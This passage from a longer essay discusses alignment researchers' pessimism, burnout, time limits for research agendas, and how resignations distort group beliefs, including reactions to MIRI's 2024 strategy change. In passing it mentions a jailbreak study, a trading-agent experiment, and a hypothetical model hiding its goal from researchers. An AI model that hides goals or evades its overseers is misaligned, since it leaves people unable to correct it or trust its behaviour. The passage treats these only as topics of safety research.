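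Such a rule sets the standard before anyone is tired or has a reputation to protect. It should define what counts as a result, since the two colleagues differed on this, and how much work a year must include to count, so that a long illness isn't mistaken for a scientific failure. Ideally, someone outside the project decides whether the researcher has met the standard. Google DeepMind's two-week limit on exploratory work is a simple rule of this kind, and Paul Christiano's estimate of when ARC's current bet might clearly fail comes close to one.

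Any limit will sometimes end good work. With the invented probabilities, one can calculate how often.

| Rule: leave if there is no result in the first | Chance of leaving a viable agenda | Chance of leaving a dead agenda |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 36% | 90% |
| 3 years | 22% | 86% |
| 5 years | 8% | 77% |

A longer limit saves more viable agendas, but researchers then spend more years on dead ones and have more time to be misled by a lucky result. If several people work on the same agenda, they can choose different limits, so that a few of them are still working on it if it recovers.

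The numbers also apply only to researchers who already know how to do the work. A commenter on *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken*, a post from November 2022, had heard from various researchers that it is hard to evaluate less than six months of research and that one to two years is more realistic. The commenter added that John Wentworth thinks people go through about five years of bad ideas before they have possibly good ones. If that is roughly true, a beginner's first two years without results are very weak evidence about the agenda, and a two-year rule would remove most newcomers just as they were becoming useful.

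Rules can also go out of date. Someone who allowed five years in 2023 may now expect AGI before that period ends. They should be free to change the rule, but a demoralized researcher will be tempted to shorten the period and a stubborn one to extend it. A sensible compromise is to write down the reason for any change and show it to a colleague who has no stake in the decision.

A preset limit is a practical answer to Feyerabend because it determines when a person reconsiders the agenda and isn't meant as proof that the agenda is dead. Support for such limits comes more from reasoning like this than from trials comparing researchers who use them with researchers who don't.

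### Pessimism and morale in 2022

In 2022, arguments about the odds of solving alignment became hard to separate from worries about morale. On 1 April, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in "Death with Dignity" that humanity was almost certainly not going to solve alignment. The date led some readers to hope it was a joke. The reply "Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs" says he was mostly serious, because its author had heard him say nearly all of it on other days.

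Yudkowsky knew that such a belief could stop people working, because doubling humanity's chances would only take them "from 0% to 0%". He therefore suggested a goal that people could actually reach, which was to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. He measured dignity by the log odds of survival. If p is the probability of survival, this is

log₂(p / (1 − p))

On a log-odds scale, raising humanity's chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% counts about as much as raising it from 25% to 40%. This makes a tiny improvement feel as worthwhile as a large one, which may well keep someone going. But they can't use the scale to decide whether to stay in the field, because the value of staying depends on how much the chance of survival rises. The first change would save humanity in one more case out of a thousand, and the second in 150 more.

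*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* reads Yudkowsky's post sympathetically, as advice meant to prevent demoralization among people who shared his pessimism. People who think that nothing they do has a decent chance of working often do nothing, instead of whatever has the best chance. They might give up alignment research and lie in bed all day, or spend a tech salary on short-term pleasures.

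For some readers it had the opposite effect. The reply called the phrase "demotivating and depressing" and proposed a different one from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A losing player can work out which cards, or "outs", would still allow a win, and then play as though one of them will turn up. The reply described this as the same strategy as Yudkowsky's with a better mindset. Evidently, a person can agree with someone else about the odds and the plan and still find their wording hard to bear.

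The author also mentioned talking the day before to a leading alignment researcher, who said that Yudkowsky's constant talk of failure had damaged their motivation. This is a second-hand report about one unnamed person, and the author did not know how large the effect was. But the researcher described lower motivation and did not say that Yudkowsky had convinced them their plans would fail.

Several readers disliked the new phrase too. They pointed out that nobody knows all the ways alignment might go well, whereas a card player knows what is in the deck. People who think they have found the only out may take reckless risks for it and damage better options they hadn't noticed. One reader doubted that a slogan that made people feel better would also direct their work usefully. Much of the argument was about which words would keep people working and thinking clearly, and it could not show whether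 Yudkowsky's discouraging estimate was right. An encouraging slogan changes the odds only if people do better work because of it.

*The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken* describes a different kind of discouragement. Its author had taken alignment seriously for about a year and was dropping out of Stanford to work on it. The post complains that the community treated research ability as fixed and easy to measure, and that it told people below some threshold to do something else. It suggests that constant hints that people aren't good enough cause much of the community's burnout, though the author did not know whether burnout was more common there than elsewhere.

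One commenter described how two beliefs combine into a trap. Believing that the world will end unless somebody solves alignment makes every other use of one's time seem pointless, and believing that one isn't good enough to solve it makes alignment research seem pointless too. This closely resembles the entrapment and subjective incompetence that de Figueiredo describes. Because the first belief is about AI and the second is about oneself, evidence for one is not evidence for the other, but someone who holds both may experience them as a single feeling of doom.

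Another commenter, who had already left AI safety, wished they had given up on it earlier and was glad to have a relaxed, well-paid job in practical machine learning. Someone asked whether the obstacles had been technical, such as failing to find new funding or a job, or psychological, such as worrying about not being good enough. The two may be hard to separate, because a rejected application can easily create that worry. The scientists who narrowly missed a grant were about as good as those who got one, but many of them must have doubted it.

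Explicit judgements of ability can be wrong as well. A third commenter recalled a 2015 workshop where a senior member of the community told them they were probably not smart enough for alignment. They had then been studying mathematics and computer science for about two hours a day for almost seven months. Other senior people encouraged them to continue, and in 2017 the person who had discouraged them admitted to having been wrong. Some readers still defended a strict filter. One argued that medicine rejects candidates at every stage and that bad alignment work can do real harm. That may justify telling some people to stop, but such advice is one person's opinion of a newcomer, not evidence about whether alignment is solvable.

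### Checking one's own pessimism

Researchers who suspect that their mood has affected their judgement can start by asking what exactly they are pessimistic about. Google DeepMind's doubts about sparse autoencoders concerned one method, which had lost to a simpler one in a test that the team expected it to win. Soares's pessimism was broader but still specific. In a passage quoted in *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, he wrote that his hope was undermined because "nobody seems to be working on the hard bits". Other people can check that claim against what researchers are doing, which is much harder to do with "it's all hopeless". But a specific complaint doesn't guarantee good judgement, since an intelligent, unhappy person can easily find specific reasons for feeling bad.

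A justified pessimist should also be able to predict what will go wrong. One way to test this is to write down the probability that each of several projects will succeed, then score the forecasts later. For example, one can square the difference between each probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) and take the average, with lower scores being better. Someone who gives ten projects a 10% chance each will score 0.09 if one succeeds, much better than the 0.25 they would get by saying 50% every time. If four succeed, they will score 0.33, worse than saying 50%. Ten projects are too few to prove much, but this check is more firmly based on evidence than any of the others.

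It also helps to ask what would count as good news. In the invented example, the chance that the agenda was viable fell to 21% after a first year without results, and a result in the second year should have raised it to 68%. A researcher who can't name any result that would raise their estimate has probably stopped using results to form it. The answer is useful evidence only if given before the result arrives. Sensible people could still disagree about how far a particular result should move the estimate.

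The order of events may offer a clue. Exhaustion can't have caused a gloomy assessment that someone wrote while still energetic, but reasons they found only after becoming exhausted deserve a second look. People remember such things badly, as Bernard Widrow's account of his own loss of enthusiasm showed, so old emails and research notes are better evidence than memory. The order can also be impossible to determine. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that he had fought hardest when humanity's chances looked closer to 50%, had burned himself out to some degree, and was now trying a little less hard. His hope and energy had declined over the same years, and each could have affected the other. Abram Demski felt somewhat burned out at MIRI but kept his confidence in the research, so exhaustion doesn't always bring pessimism.

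The obvious way to test whether pessimism comes from tiredness is to take a proper rest. If the pessimism disappears after a month away from work, although nothing has happened in the field, tiredness probably caused much of it. If it remains, the result is harder to interpret. De Figueiredo cites a study of patients with inflammatory bowel disease who were still demoralized four years later, even though their mental disorders had gone. Demoralization can evidently last much longer than a holiday, so pessimism that remains after one may still not be based on good evidence. People who come back to the same office and the same failing project also have the same reasons for feeling bad, which may be irrelevant to the agenda's chances.

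Finally, researchers can ask whether well-informed people outside their own circle agree with them. Someone who works on a different agenda is unlikely to share the exhaustion of having spent the past two years failing at this one. But outsiders may have got their opinion from insiders. Under the November 2022 post, one reader argued that experts in the relevant subjects found the community's expectations of doom laughable. Another replied that plenty of experts were concerned, and cited a survey with a median estimate of 2% for an outcome as bad as extinction. A third asked how many of the concerned experts had reached their view through ideas that came from the same community. If most of them had, their agreement added little. Deciding who is both informed and independent takes judgement, and a small field may have hardly any such people.

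These checks can reveal that someone's mood has affected their estimate, but not that the estimate is wrong. A researcher may be demoralized and also have an agenda that really has failed. Rest or treatment could help them feel better, but they should still change agendas. Another researcher might recover, look again at two years that really were unproductive, and arrive at the same 15% estimate. With the numbers used here, that was just enough to make staying for a third year worthwhile.

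## How departures affect the researchers who stay

When someone leaves alignment research, colleagues may take it as a sign that the research isn't working. Even if they ignore it, the group's average opinion changes because it no longer includes that person's view. The departure also makes the remaining work either more or less worth doing.

### What colleagues can learn from a resignation

People quit for many reasons, so an unexplained resignation is weak evidence that a research agenda is failing. Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher has a 30% chance of resigning this year if the agenda is failing and a 20% chance if it is viable. If the researcher resigns, a colleague who thought the two equally likely should lower their estimate that the agenda is viable from 50% to 40%.

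Several resignations may provide little more evidence than one. quevivasbien's *A potential problem with group epistemics* describes how people treat each other's beliefs as evidence and forget that those beliefs rest partly on information they already have. If a team's latest experiment gave a result three times as likely if the agenda is failing as if it is working, anyone who thought the agenda had a 50% chance of working should now think it has a 25% chance. If three members resign because of that result, a fourth who has also seen it learns almost nothing new from their resignations. Counting each resignation as another experiment of the same strength would wrongly lower the fourth member's estimate to about 1%.

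A similar doubt applies to MIRI's pessimism about the whole field. A commenter on *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. The commenter compared them to the physicists of the late 1800s, who spent decades looking for the ether because they were committed to the idea of absolute rest. If the comparison is fair, ten failed approaches might be little more reason for pessimism than one. But supporters of nearly any failed field could make the same argument, since a newcomer with different assumptions might always succeed.

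### How an average can rise when nobody has learned anything

Suppose ten researchers estimate the chance that technical work will succeed in time.

| Who leaves | Remaining estimates (%) | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2, 5, 10, 20, 30, 50, 70, 80, 90, 95 | 45% |
| The three most pessimistic | 20, 30, 50, 70, 80, 90, 95 | 62% |
| The two most pessimistic and the two most optimistic | 10, 20, 30, 50, 70, 80 | 43% |

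When the three most pessimistic researchers leave, the mean rises by 17 points although nobody has learned anything. When the most pessimistic and most optimistic researchers both leave, the mean barely moves, but those who remain disagree less, which an outsider could mistake for a growing consensus.

The average in a survey of current researchers can even rise when every one of them has become more pessimistic. If the three departures lead each of the seven who stay to lower their estimate by 10 points, the mean is still 52%, which is higher than before the departures. To avoid this problem, a survey would have to ask the same people the same question each year, including those who had left. Nobody appears to have done this for alignment.

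At MIRI, the agent foundations team, who were optimistic about their research, left instead, while their sceptical sponsors stayed. The average opinion of that research within MIRI must have fallen as a result, even if nobody changed their mind. The average across the field may not have changed, because the team planned to continue independently.

### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is the classic account of this kind of loss. People who think an organisation is getting worse can leave (exit) or complain and try to improve it (voice). Hirschman worried that those who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so the organisation loses the critics who might have saved it. Loyalty can help by keeping them there long enough to argue for improvements.

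Lisa Thiergart voiced her dissent in a footnote to MIRI's announcement. Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed its agenda, so its members did not have to resign to work on something else.

Hirschman's choice between leaving and speaking up is less stark in alignment, because people who leave a job often keep arguing with their former colleagues online. Richard Ngo and Adrià Garriga-Alonso both did, and Jacob Coxon reached far more people by resigning than he could have at an internal meeting. But people who leave a company no longer see its unpublished results or take part in its private decisions, where a well-informed sceptic would be hardest to replace.

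### Do the remaining members become more extreme?

Yudkowsky made a related argument in his 2007 essay *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*. Physicists can cool a cloud of atoms by trapping it behind an energy barrier that only the fastest atoms can cross. Each atom that escapes takes more than the average energy with it, so the remaining atoms are colder on average. Yudkowsky suggested that when a group suffers a shock, its more sceptical members leave first, and extreme believers are left talking with slightly less extreme ones. This can happen without anyone being irrational. According to a commenter on *Evaporative cooling of group beliefs: current example*, Russell Hardin had proposed the mechanism earlier in a book on rational choice theory.

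The arithmetic is sound, but later research has cast doubt on one of Yudkowsky's examples. It comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), a book by three psychologists about a group near Chicago who expected a great flood on 21 December 1954 and hoped flying saucers would rescue them. The psychologists reported that when neither came, the group kept their beliefs and began to recruit others. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, used newly unsealed archives to argue that the leader recanted and the group dissolved. One of the psychologists had posed as a spiritual authority and helped to bring about the events he was supposed to be observing. In *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a LessWrong discussion of the article, one participant suspected that Kelly was overstating the discrepancy, but had read neither the book nor the documents.

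Kelly also lists later studies of failed prophecies. In one from 1983, a failed prediction reduced a Baha'i group's size, conviction and enthusiasm. If the main effect had been sceptics leaving, average conviction should have risen as the group shrank. Kelly adds that survivorship bias makes it look as though groups usually survive such failures.

Studies of other groups give the idea more support. *Echo Chambers Exist! (But They're Full of Opposing Views)* (2020) cites work by Matz and Wood showing that people changed groups when they faced disagreement within their own, though the paper's title suggests that disagreement does not drive everybody out. *Jointly modelling the evolution of social structure and language in online communities* (2024) describes a study of an attempt to shut down a platform for publishing people's private details (doxxing). The attempt mainly affected casual users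 rather than core members, as Yudkowsky would have expected. But it also attracted new users who were more toxic when they joined, so arrivals changed the group as well.

None of these studies is about researchers. After a selective departure, the people who stay may talk each other into stronger views. In *Conformity and the Dangers of Group Polarization*, Sunstein (2019) says that hundreds of studies have found that groups usually become more extreme in the direction they already leaned. Members hear mostly arguments for the favoured side, gain confidence when others agree, and adjust their opinions to be liked. Departures make this worse because the group starts its next discussion from a more extreme position. Sunstein expects larger shifts among people with a strong shared identity, which describes parts of the alignment community fairly well.

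Keeping the sceptics may not be enough if they stay quiet. In an experiment Sunstein describes, groups of three chose among three job candidates, one of whom was clearly the best. Each person had only some of the information. Almost no group chose the best candidate, because members tended to share what favoured the emerging winner and keep the rest to themselves. Researchers on an alignment team might hold back a failed replication in the same way.

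Yudkowsky advised tolerating dissenters well past the point where removing them seems justified. A group that ejects its most unusual member makes someone else the most unusual, and may soon eject them too. But he also saw some truth in Thomas Kuhn's view that scientists make real progress only once they stop explaining their assumptions to outsiders. Seven believers may well get more done than ten people who debate every week whether the agenda is worth pursuing, though the seven shouldn't rely on one another to estimate its chances of success.

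### If everyone took the same advice

Departures also change how much good the remaining researchers can do. The optimist from the earlier example estimated *need* at 0.05 and found that staying was worth 0.0000025, compared with 0.00001 for another job. If half the field leaves, the problem is more likely to remain unsolved, so *need* might double to 0.1, and the optimist's *share* might double to 0.002. Staying would then be worth 0.00001, the same as the other job.

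That assumes the remaining researchers can do the work without the others. If losing half the field also halves the chance of success, to 0.05, staying is worth only 0.000005 and the optimist should still leave. Departures can therefore persuade others to stay if researchers are interchangeable, but set off more departures if they depend on each other. Both patterns appeared after leading life scientists died. Their former collaborators published less, and outsiders published more.

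Garriga-Alonso told everyone outside Anthropic to do something else, although he thought alignment would be in terrible shape if everybody quit. Each outsider can reasonably conclude that the field would manage without them, but they can't all be right if the field needs some of them.

Naming one company avoids part of the problem, since people know whether they work there. But the level of investment Garriga-Alonso thought was working included researchers outside it. Some of his evidence also came from them, including Apollo's trading-agent experiment and FAR.AI's jailbreak study. If those researchers had already followed his advice, he would have had less reason to think alignment was going well, and Anthropic would have had fewer people checking its claims.

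If researchers on a small agenda left at random, too few could remain to continue it. Suppose an agenda needs six people and has ten, each with an independent 40% chance of leaving. On average six stay, but there is a 37% chance that fewer than six do. If all ten are reacting to the same encouraging result, they may all leave at once.

Disagreement limits the danger, because only people who believe Garriga-Alonso's argument have a reason to follow it, and many clearly don't believe it. Those who do could leave one at a time and say so publicly, so that the next person can see how many are left. Funders can coordinate this better, since they can see several groups at once and pay somebody to stay. Having too many researchers is also easier to correct than having too few. Some can leave the next year, but a field that has lost too many must find people who have moved away, let their skills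 lapse and perhaps come to like their new jobs.

### Reactions to MIRI's announcement

MIRI's change of strategy in January 2024 was more public than most individual departures. One commenter on the announcement said that MIRI's "giving up" had "severely demoralized many young, motivated individuals" who might have helped solve the problem. Another reader predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would dissuade people from technical research. Another commenter worried that a "miasma of generalized hopelessness" would make people less likely to try new ideas.

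Others praised MIRI's humility in admitting that its old plan was no longer the best one. One person replied to the complaint about demoralization by saying that people should do what they think works, not what they think is hopeless but "might trick others into trying anyway". This person had also found MIRI's decision demoralizing, but intended to keep working to prevent a catastrophe.

In the same discussion, Wei Dai warned that MIRI could lose its credibility if it staked everything on alignment being hard and the field then appeared to make progress. Another participant answered that MIRI should say what it believes, and that if it proves wrong, people should trust it less on other subjects and place more trust in the organisations that were right. This is another good reason for candour in public. If MIRI had hidden its pessimism to keep up morale, nobody could have held the forecast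 against it later, and its expressions of hope would have been weaker evidence.

There is very little evidence of how the announcement affected people's careers. The complaint gives no figures for the "many" it mentions, and the one person who described their own reaction was discouraged but did not leave. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of applications to technical and policy programmes before and after January 2024. Such a comparison would help, although applications might also have changed because interest in AI was rising after ChatGPT and more policy jobs were probably opening up.

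Even a clear drop in technical applications would not show that MIRI had done harm, because if its forecast is right, the people who moved into policy are probably doing more good there. If the forecast is wrong, MIRI may have discouraged someone whose technical work would have been decisive.

### What makes a farewell useful

A resignation can be much better evidence when the person explains it in writing. In the first example, a colleague who knew only that someone had left lowered their estimate from 50% to 40%. If the person explains that the agenda failed a fair test, and such a failure is three times as likely when the agenda is no good, a colleague who didn't know about the test should lower their estimate to 25%. If the person convincingly explains that they left for family reasons, as Geoffrey Irving did, the estimate should return to 50%.

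The most useful accounts describe what the author tried and what happened, in enough detail for others to disagree. Google DeepMind's post on sparse autoencoders did this, but Nate Soares's verdict on MIRI's private research did not. Authors can also help readers avoid counting the same evidence twice by separating what they saw themselves from what they heard from colleagues.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's change of career shows why a departing researcher's argument for new work cannot replace an account of how the old work went. He spent seven years as a researcher at MIRI and then co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes human germline engineering (changing genes in ways that children inherit), according to Doom Debates' *Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies* (2025). He hopes that more intelligent people could solve alignment, and he wants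 AGI development to stop in the meantime. The halt would have to be long, since even a child born with edited genes tomorrow would take about two decades to become a researcher.

In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, tsvibt (2025) considers whether human intelligence amplification would increase existential risk by producing more clever people who then build misaligned AGI. Several people had asked him this, and he had previously taken it for granted that more brainpower was good for humanity. His answer matters to anyone thinking of joining him, because it bears on whether amplification is a good alternative to alignment research. But it doesn't show agent foundations researchers which approaches he tried at MIRI or why they fell short. His choice to work on amplification is also not independent confirmation of Soares and Yudkowsky's view that making humans smarter should come before solving alignment,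 because he spent years at the same organisation and probably heard many of the same arguments.

People who write about why they left should also say what would change their minds. Someone might write that they left because no method could reveal a goal a model was hiding. If a method later does so in a fair test, both they and their former colleagues will know that this reason no longer holds, and that it may be time for them to come back.
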